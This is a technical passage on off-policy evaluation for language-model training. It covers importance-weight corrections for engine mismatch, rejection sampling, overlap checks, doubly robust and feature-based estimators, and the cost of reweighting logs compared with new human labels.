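The new reference loosens the constraint on the policy, so Ackermann and colleagues tested whether weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO, with a smaller β, would produce the same gain. The smaller β improved the scores, but not to the level of the full method. A weaker penalty therefore does not explain the whole gain, but the test does not show how much of it comes from the weights.

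Retraining the reward model more often made the results worse, although in theory it should be retrained after every update. The proposed explanation is that each reset leaves the value network inaccurate for a while. This is plausible, because the network's errors were high for about the first 20,000 samples after a reset.

Evidence for real reweighting comes from a smaller experiment with two-dimensional actions, a single state, a reward model with four hidden units and exact weights. The original reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, but the reweighted one was accurate near the current policy. Training with the reweighted model came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled. This supports the argument about inconsistency in settings where the weights are manageable. The language-model experiments support the staged training procedure, but give almost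 no evidence on whether importance weights can correct a reward model for text.

Other methods apply weights to DPO. Weighted preference optimization multiplies each pair's loss by the current policy's probabilities but doesn't divide by the first policy's. Ackermann and colleagues show that this corrects for the change of policy only if the first policy gave every response the same probability. It still beat ordinary DPO on Pythia 1B summaries, by 47.0 to 43.7 percent. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that DPO's results can also get worse as training continues.

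### Caps for small mismatches between engines

Clipped and flattened weights have worked better when the two policies are nearly the same, as when an inference engine and the training software run identical parameters. *Rollout Correction*, a documentation page for the open-source training framework verl, describes using importance weights and rejection sampling for a wider range of causes of mismatch, including outdated checkpoints and replayed old samples.

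*Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares such corrections on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. Small rounding differences can change which subnetworks a token passes through, so the two engines occasionally assign the same token very different probabilities. All the corrections discussed here weight individual tokens, not whole responses.

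Truncated importance sampling caps each token's ratio at a constant. Yu and colleagues object that the ratio mixes the engines' disagreement with the model's confidence. If p is the token's probability in the training software and ε is the difference between the log-odds that the two engines give it, then:

token ratio = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

The same disagreement moves the ratio far from 1 for an improbable token and hardly at all for a nearly certain one. In their measurements, the typical size of ε changed by less than a factor of two as 1 − p varied across six orders of magnitude. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, therefore caps exp(ε) at 1 + λ, which is equivalent to:

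weight = min(token ratio, 1 + λ(1 − p))

The paper sets λ = 2.3, which gives a cap of 3.07 for a token with probability 0.1, about 2 at 0.565 and 1.02 at 0.99. It holds the cap constant once 1 − p falls below 0.005, where rounding in the stored log-probabilities would dominate.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three seeds. The "discard" column reports results for IcePop, which drops tokens whose ratios fall outside a fixed interval.

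| Model | No correction | Exact ratio | Fixed cap | Discard | Calibrated cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 30.99% | 32.48% | 31.40% | 34.18% | 34.78% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.83% | 35.47% | 36.02% | 36.73% | 37.16% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.26% | 68.72% | 69.14% | 68.99% | 69.88% |

The calibrated cap has the highest average on every model, but it beats discarding by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the standard deviations across seeds are about 0.3 to 0.7. Exact ratios do worse than no correction on one model. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96 percent of the variance, which is why the method caps only from above.

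Which tokens were capped mattered far more than how many. On the smallest model, a fixed cap of 1.13 affected 4.3 percent of tokens, close to the calibrated cap's 3.8 percent, but average accuracy fell to 8.88 percent. The fixed cap acts mainly on tokens the model is uncertain about.

Raising small weights was even more harmful. When the researchers kept the upper cap and added a lower limit of (1 + p)/2, accuracy fell to 6.01 percent, below the untrained model's 28.93 percent. Flattening and mixing also raise weights below 1, so they give extra influence to text that the current policy would seldom write. However, the failure occurred over repeated training updates, where such errors can accumulate, so it does not measure the bias of a single estimate from a log.

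### Budgeted rejection sampling

Rejection sampling deletes outputs at random so that the remaining ones follow the target distribution. If λ is at least the largest weight, keeping each output with probability w/λ, where w is its weight, gives exact samples from the optimized policy. In the four-response example, λ = 4 keeps a quarter of the log. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, a few rare tokens can make the required λ so large that almost no outputs are kept.

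*Jackpot* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller λ and keeps each token with probability min(1, w/λ). The kept tokens have probabilities proportional to μ · min(w, λ), so this budgeted version produces the same distribution as self-normalized weights capped at λ. With λ = 2, it keeps 40 percent of the four-response log, and D makes up a quarter of the kept responses, as in the table for the cap.

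*Jackpot* also gives a reason to prefer capping by proving that it minimizes the KL divergence of the target from the kept distribution among all rules that keep a given share of the samples. In the example, capping reduces that divergence from 0.46 to 0.05 nats.

The method handles a much larger mismatch than the one between two engines running the same model. Chen and colleagues train a large model on responses written by a smaller one. They find that the KL divergence between different models is often ten times that caused by outdated samples or by quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision. After rejection, they add capped weights and compare the result with truncated importance sampling.

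| Writer and trained model | Benchmark | Trained on its own responses | Truncated weights | Budgeted rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, 4B | MATH-500 | 80.8% | 73.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 4B | AMC 2022–23 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | MATH-500 | 79.5% | 76.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | AMC 2022–23 | 61.1% | 56.6% | 62.0% |

Training remained stable for up to 300 updates. The method made little difference for smaller mismatches. When quantization caused the mismatch, the method scored 81.3 percent on MATH-500, compared with 83.7 percent for truncated weights.

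Besides using rejection, Chen and colleagues train the small model at each step to imitate the larger one, which stops the two from drifting apart. The runs with truncated weights in the table include a similar imitation term, so the improvement can be attributed to rejection and its reweighting. But both methods receive new responses from a policy that is kept close to the trained model, whereas the policy that generated a fixed log does not change as training proceeds.

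## Measuring overlap and estimating without it

Before choosing a correction, a laboratory can measure how much of the optimized policy's output its log could contain. This takes computing time but no new human ratings:

1. Sample several hundred responses from the optimized policy, using prompts from the log and the decoding settings planned for deployment. Save each token's identity and probability.
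2. Run the logging model on each prompt and response. A single pass gives its next-token probabilities at every position.
3. At each position, apply the recorded temperature and truncation in the order the inference engine used. Check whether the response's token is in the allowed set.
4. Count the responses that contain at least one forbidden token. Their share estimates the uncovered mass.
5. For every other response, add up the log ratios of optimized to logging probability over its tokens, using the rescaled logging probabilities. Plot these log weights.

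Mask replay, described earlier, removes forbidden tokens from the optimized policy. This procedure leaves the policy unchanged and counts how often it uses them.

If 100 of 400 responses sampled from the optimized policy contain a forbidden token, the uncovered mass is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.02. If none do, the uncovered mass is below 0.0075 with 95 percent confidence. One minus the average importance weight on the log estimates the same quantity, but it can be far off when important responses are rare in the log.

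The procedure requires the logging model itself, because stored masks apply only to the responses they came with. The laboratory must also have kept the full prompts, including any system prompt, and every decoding setting, including defaults from configuration files, repetition penalties and lists of banned words. If a provider has retired the model, the laboratory can compute only the average weight, and only if the log includes the probabilities used in sampling.

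Numerical differences between software versions cause false alarms. At the mismatch rate given earlier, they would affect about a quarter of 500-token responses. A laboratory can measure its false-alarm rate by running the procedure on the log's own responses. Suppose the procedure flags 26 percent of the log's responses and 60 percent of the optimized policy's. If false alarms are independent of real exclusions, the covered mass is 0.40 / 0.74 = 0.54 and the uncovered mass is 0.46.

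### What the results permit

| Result | What the log can support |
|---|---|
| Almost every response has a forbidden token | No useful estimate of the mean outcome, however large the log |
| Some responses have one | A range at least as wide as their share, for outcomes from 0 to 1 |
| None has one, but many weights exceed the number of labeled entries | Also only a wide range, because the log probably contains no such responses |
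| None has one, and nearly all weights are far below the number of entries | An ordinary reweighted estimate |

The third row follows from the definition of the weights. On average, a log of n entries contains at most n/t responses with weights above t. With 10,000 entries, there is at most a 1 percent chance that the log contains any response with a weight above one million (a log weight above 13.8).

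The plot also helps an analyst choose a cutoff. As the Bing engineers did, the analyst can discard logged responses with weights above a cutoff b and treat that part of the optimized policy's output as uncovered. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the standard error of the estimate from the remaining responses is at most √(b/n), and the worst-case range is as wide as the share of sampled responses that are forbidden or above the cutoff. With log-normal weights at 5 nats and 10,000 labeled entries, a cutoff of b = 25 keeps the standard error to at most 0.05 but leaves a range 0.71 wide. With a million entries, b can rise to 2,500 for the same standard error, and the range narrows to 0.19.

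### Three remedies for unsupported actions

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that when a log is missing some actions, choosing the policy with the highest weighted average reward can select a poor policy, even with unlimited data. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy's uncovered mass is 0.6, its estimate can rise to −0.1, because plain weighting counts each missing reward as 0, the best possible value.

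They compare three remedies:

- **Restricting the actions.** Set the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescale the rest.
- **Extrapolating the rewards.** Assign each unsupported action either the lowest possible reward or the prediction of a regression model fitted to the log.
- **Restricting the policy.** Allow unsupported actions, but limit the total probability that a policy can give them.

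The third remedy uses the average weight to estimate uncovered mass. It adds a constant k to every logged reward during training, so a policy gains k for each unit of probability it moves from unsupported to supported actions. The researchers try several values of k and keep the one that performs best on validation data.

One experiment used CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The action was to name a class, and the reward was 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The logging policy was a neural network that had 57 percent accuracy after only two training passes through 35,000 labeled images. The researchers sharpened its probabilities by varying amounts and set any below 0.01 to zero. The other experiment used credit-card records with 28 features. The first 20 described the situation, and the other 8 served as the rewards of eight possible actions.

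As the share of unsupported actions grew, plain weighting got worse on both datasets, especially after the researchers shifted the rewards to run from −1 to 0. Restricting the actions also did poorly, probably because it often excluded the best action. Regression tended to do better than assuming the lowest reward. Policy restriction and doubly robust estimation, described below, did well on both datasets. When the researchers gave the regression model fewer input features, every method that relied on it did much worse, while policy restriction was unaffected.

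Policy restriction still requires choosing k without observing the missing rewards. Sachdeva and colleagues propose the MinSup rule, which replaces them with the estimated mean reward of the least probable actions in the log. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 for three ways of choosing k.

| Unsupported actions | True rewards known | Lowest reward assumed | MinSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
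| 60% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 69% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| 77% | 85.3% | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| 81% | 85.2% | 83.5% | 84.7% |

The original table labels these figures as error rates, but they must be accuracies, since choosing with the true rewards gives the highest values.

Accuracy barely falls even when four fifths of the actions are missing. As with the translation logs, the network can probably learn about a class from other images. MinSup is therefore useful for choosing a setting, but not necessarily for estimating a policy's value. In the four-response example without D, the least probable logged response is C, so MinSup would give D an outcome of 0.7. The estimated mean would then be 0.61, but the true mean is 0.45.

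### The remedies applied to language models

For a language model, restricting the actions means allowing only tokens in the logging model's top-p set, which requires running both models. After several rounds of training on logs from successive policies, it could require running every earlier logging model too. Sachdeva and colleagues consider this a serious drawback.

Extrapolation is easier for text than in their experiments, where the program had to consider every unsupported action. The replay procedure finds uncovered responses among the optimized policy's own samples, and an outcome model can then predict a rating for each. Assigning each one the lowest possible rating instead gives the lower worst-case bound. A developer could rank training checkpoints by that bound, which would favor those that stay close to the log.

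Policy restriction would need a different implementation, because the average weight is too noisy for whole responses. During training, a developer could run the logging model on each new sample and subtract a penalty from the reward if the sample contained a forbidden token. Limiting the uncovered mass to 0.1 for 1,000-token responses would allow only about one forbidden token in 9,500. If truncation keeps 0.99 of the mass per token, the value used earlier, even the untruncated reference policy exceeds that limit. The developer would then have to log responses without truncation or truncate the optimized policy as well.

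These experiments provide little evidence about how well these methods would work for text. They had at most ten actions per decision, and the cutoff of 0.01 kept every weight at or below 100. The researchers chose the cutoff to study missing actions without having to control variance, but a log of long responses has both problems.

### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts from an outcome model's predictions and uses the log to correct them:

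estimate = (average of f over responses sampled from π) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ · (uᵢ − fᵢ)

Here f is the outcome predicted for a response, such as a calibrated proxy reward. The first term needs no human ratings. The second is the reweighted average error of f on the logged responses.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, show that the bias is the average, over the new policy's actions, of a product:

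(outcome model's error) × (1 − true logging probability / assumed logging probability)

The product is zero if either the outcome model or the logging probability is exactly right, which explains the name. But if the true logging probability is zero, the second factor is 1 for any positive probability the analyst assumes, so the outcome model's error on uncovered responses remains in full. Sachdeva and colleagues reach the same conclusion by splitting the estimator into supported and unsupported actions.

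In the four-response example without D, the fitted line predicts a mean outcome of 0.72 for the optimized policy. The correction from the logged data is only 0.002 because the line fits A, B and C well, so the doubly robust estimate is still 0.72, far above the true mean of 0.45.

With complete overlap, the correction works. The line then predicts 0.52, the reweighted error is 0.07, and the estimate converges to 0.45. The outcome model can also make the estimate less noisy. In experiments on nine classification datasets, Dudík and colleagues found that doubly robust estimates had smaller typical errors than plain weighting, while predictions alone had a much larger bias. But the log contained uniformly random choices among 4 to 26 classes, so no weight exceeded 26.

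In the four-response example, the outcome model barely helps. The variance multiplied by n is 0.196 with or without it. The line reduces the contributions of B and C, but its largest error is on D, which also has the largest weight. A line fitted with importance weights would reduce that figure to 0.057, but estimating that line from a real log raises the same problem of extreme weights.

An optimized policy tends to produce this combination of large errors and large weights. Dudík and colleagues point out that an outcome model fitted without knowledge of the new policy may be accurate mainly where accuracy doesn't matter for that policy. For language models, this problem is worse if f depends on the proxy reward, because training has pushed the policy toward f's errors. An outcome model not used in training avoids that direct pressure, but it must still extrapolate to unfamiliar text.

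### Assuming that similar responses have similar outcomes

The worst-case bounds allow an uncovered response to have any outcome on the scale. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow them by assuming that the average outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases. Their distances are between contexts, such as website users, with the action held fixed. Applied to responses, the assumption gives:

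lowest possible outcome of y = largest value of f(j) − L · distance(y, j) over covered responses j

highest possible outcome of y = smallest value of f(j) + L · distance(y, j) over covered responses j

If a limit falls outside the outcome scale, the analyst replaces it with the nearest end of the scale. The outcome model f now needs to be accurate only for covered responses.

Suppose A, B, C and D lie on a line at positions 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the log never contains D. With L = 1, C alone implies that D's outcome is between 0.5 and 0.9. The optimized policy's mean would then be between 0.53 and 0.69, compared with the worst-case range of 0.33 to 0.73. But the true mean is 0.45, which is outside the narrower range. D is close to C but has a much worse outcome, so the assumption holds only if L is at least 2. With L = 2, the range is 0.45 to 0.73.

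Khan and colleagues warn that the steepest change in outcome observed in the log gives only a minimum for L, because outcomes may vary more sharply where there is no overlap. The steepest change among A, B and C is 0.75 per unit of distance, so L = 1 looks cautious but may still be too low. A small log can also lead to an underestimate of L among covered cases. In one experiment by Khan and colleagues, the fitted model satisfied L = 2 in every sample of 4,000 observations but in only 11 percent of samples of 10,000.

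They also tested the bounds on news articles that Yahoo had shown to visitors at random. They used one hour of data to simulate a log in which some visitors saw only the articles expected to do well, then estimated click rates for policies that showed the full selection to more visitors. Between 4.3 and 16.8 percent of the points lacked overlap. With L = 1, the intervals were 73.5 to 91.5 percent narrower than the worst-case ones, and the improvement was smallest where the most data was missing. For larger values of L, the intervals consistently overlapped the 95 percent confidence interval from the fully random data.

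Khan and colleagues recommend starting from the decision instead of fixing L in advance. For one policy, they could guarantee a click rate of at least 4.5 percent if L was no more than 0.5. They then had to judge whether that bound on L was plausible. A laboratory could similarly ask how smooth human ratings would have to be to guarantee that optimization had helped.

Choosing a distance is difficult for text. The Yahoo visitors had five numerical features, but embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts for comparison, often have hundreds or thousands. Khan and colleagues note that most points in such a space may be far apart, which makes the bounds loose. Halving their guaranteed error takes 2^(d+2) times as much data in d dimensions, or 128 times as much for five features and about 5 × 10³⁰ times as much for 100. Distances can also be misleading, since adding "not" to a medical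 instruction changes few words but may reverse its value. The assumption is most plausible when a response is uncovered only because of one unusual adjective.

### Weighting on features instead of exact text

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, keep importance weighting but apply it to features of an action:

feature weight = probability of the features under π / probability of the features under μ

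A response's features might be its length, its tone and whether it refuses the request. The estimate is still the average of weight times outcome. It is unbiased under two assumptions:

- **Common feature support:** the logging policy can produce every combination of features that the optimized policy can.
- **No direct effect:** once the features are known, the exact response makes no further difference to the expected outcome.

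Support for features is easier to achieve than support for exact texts, because different texts can share the same features. In a three-action example by Saito and Joachims, the logging policy never chooses one action, which the new policy chooses 20 percent of the time. Every feature still appears in the log, and weighting by features instead of actions lowers the largest weight from 4 to 1.5.

A laboratory can estimate the feature probabilities by generating unlabeled responses from both policies and counting how often each combination of features appears. If there are too many combinations to count, it can train a classifier to predict from a response's features which policy produced it. If the two sets of responses are equally large and the classifier gives probability c that a response came from the optimized policy, the weight is c / (1 − c). Neither method uses token probabilities,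 so errors in the recorded ones don't affect the estimates.

The second assumption is much harder to satisfy. In the four-response example without D, suppose A and B are cautious while C and D are confident. The optimized policy writes confident responses 70 percent of the time and the logging policy 25 percent, so the feature weights are 2.8 for confident responses and 0.4 for cautious ones. The estimated mean outcome is 0.59 instead of the true 0.45 because the estimate uses C's outcome in place of D's. The feature weights average exactly 1, so the average-weight check does not detect that D is missing.

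Saito and Joachims show that the bias depends on how much responses with the same features differ both in outcome and in ordinary importance weight. It therefore vanishes if the policies differ only in how often they produce each set of features, as in the earlier example of a policy that refuses more often but words its refusals and answers the same way. Otherwise, it tends to grow as the policies diverge. Using the proxy reward as the only feature would assume that responses with the same score have the same average outcome under both policies, but a laboratory testing its proxy wants to find out whether they do.

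In simulations with 10,000 logged entries, feature weights reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 1.4 with 10 actions and 12.4 with 5,000. The simulated rewards depended only on the features, so the second assumption held by design. When as many as 900 of 1,000 actions were unavailable to the logging policy, the method remained accurate with the true feature weights but was less accurate with estimated ones. Hiding some features improved the results up to a point, because coarser weights varied less.

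On data from an online fashion store with 240 items, feature weights beat ordinary weights in about 80 percent of runs when an algorithm chose which features to use. Otherwise, the two methods performed about equally. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that these methods also require someone to have identified suitable features. For a policy optimized against a reward model, the relevant feature may be a new kind of mistake that nobody has identified yet.

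### Changing what goes into the log

If a laboratory expects to evaluate later policies, the simplest way to prepare its logs is to turn off truncation for a small share of traffic from the start. In the six-word example, a 5 percent untruncated slice gives "brilliant" a logging probability of 0.002, so it appears about 20 times in 10,000 entries, with a weight of 250. For that one position, the log is about as informative as 80 direct samples. A fully untruncated log would be about as informative as 1,500, and a fully truncated one cannot give an unbiased estimate at any size. The slice exposes few users to low-probability tokens, but it does not reduce the divergence that accumulates over long responses.

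Narita and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement, in which choices were random for a small group and followed a deterministic rule for everyone else. Estimates from both groups together had smaller errors than estimates from the random group alone. Unlike weighting by the full mixture's probabilities, their method requires additional assumptions about how outcomes vary.

If the new policy already exists, the laboratory can let it write a share e of the logged responses:

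μ_mix(y) = (1 − e) · μ(y) + e · π(y)

If the optimized policy π generates a fraction e of the log, the probability of each response y under the mixture is at least e · π(y), so no weight exceeds 1/e. In the four-response example without D, when the optimized policy generates 10 percent of the log, 10,000 entries are worth about 2,200 direct samples, although only 1,000 came from that policy. When the policies are far apart, the older responses have weights near zero, and the log is worth little more than the new responses alone.

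The limit of 1/e applies only if the analyst uses the mixture probability for every response, which requires running both models on each one. Dividing by the probability from whichever model wrote the response would bring back the extreme weights. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020) note in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* that when the number of entries from each policy is fixed, either kind of weight can give the lower variance, depending on the problem. They derive an estimator with the smallest achievable variance, but it requires consistent estimates of the outcomes.

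Douglas and colleagues ask which log is best for evaluating a known policy. For yes/no outcomes, the ideal logging probability is proportional to the policy's own probability times the square root of the chance of success. If the outcomes in the first four-response example are treated as chances of success, this log gives a variance only 8 percent lower than sampling directly from the optimized policy, and constructing it requires knowing the outcomes beforehand. A poorly designed log can raise the variance by much more. In their simulation with 10,000 actions, 1,000 log entries concentrated on promising actions were as informative as 100,000 uniformly random entries.

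Using logs from intermediate checkpoints can also reduce the distance to the final policy. Suppose rewards are normally distributed, as in the earlier example, and the final policy is 10 nats from the reference. A checkpoint with three quarters of the final rise in proxy reward is 0.6 nats from the final policy. About 350 labels on its responses are as informative as 100 labels on responses from the final policy, while a checkpoint with half the rise would need about 15,000. Labeling responses from late checkpoints therefore gives more information per label.

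*Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (Kato and Kaneko, 2020) studies logs from a policy that changes in stages. It combines doubly robust estimates from each stage, ideally giving more influence to those with lower variance. This method relies on large samples at every stage and is risky when importance weights are extreme. A log from the reference policy may contain none of the responses with large weights, so its estimated variance would be misleadingly small and the least useful stage could receive the most influence. A laboratory can check each stage by averaging its weights over responses sampled from the final policy, which estimates one plus the chi-squared divergence. The check needs no labels, but it does need enough samples to include the largest weights that matter.

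### The cost of new labels

A laboratory that can sample the optimized policy can also ask people to rate the samples. For a yes/no outcome, 400 new ratings give a standard error of at most √(0.25/400) = 0.025, however far the policy diverges from the log and even if overlap fails. For log-normal weights, the effective fraction derived earlier gives the number of labeled log entries needed for the same precision.

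| KL divergence (nats per response) | Log entries equivalent to 400 new labels |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 8.8 million |

At five minutes per rating, 400 ratings take about 33 hours, and 8.8 million take more than 700,000 hours. The log-normal formula may overstate the requirement. Under Chatterjee and Diaconis's less demanding rule, a log that covers 90 percent of the optimized policy's responses at 5 nats must be large enough to contain weights of about 8,500. About one logged response in 230,000 has a weight that large, so the log would need about 230,000 entries, 575 times as many as 400.

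Reweighting uses labels that already exist, so it can be worthwhile for small changes of policy. By the same formula, a log with 278,496 entries, the number of comparisons Ackermann and colleagues used, is worth at least 400 direct labels if the divergence is no more than about 3.3 nats per entry. An entry that compares two responses splits that divergence between them, leaving only about 1.6 nats for each.

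Using the log can also reduce new labeling. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) collect new outcomes only for unsupported actions and reuse the log for the rest. In the four-response example where the log lacks D, the log contributes 0.33 to the mean, and new ratings of D contribute the missing 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Because D has a weight of only 0.4 in the mean, 64 ratings of it are enough to limit its contribution to the standard error to 0.025. This approach reduces the number of labels needed only if the log gives a precise estimate for the covered part.

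Estimating how often a rare outcome occurs takes many more ratings. If one response in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, 400 randomly chosen responses will contain none about two thirds of the time. Estimating that rate to within about 10 percent of its value takes roughly 100,000 ratings. A laboratory can reduce this number by using an automatic classifier to select suspicious responses more often. It then records each response's selection probability and weights the rating by the inverse of that probability. Because the laboratory sets the probabilities, it can guarantee overlap by giving every response some chance of selection, including those the classifier labels safe.
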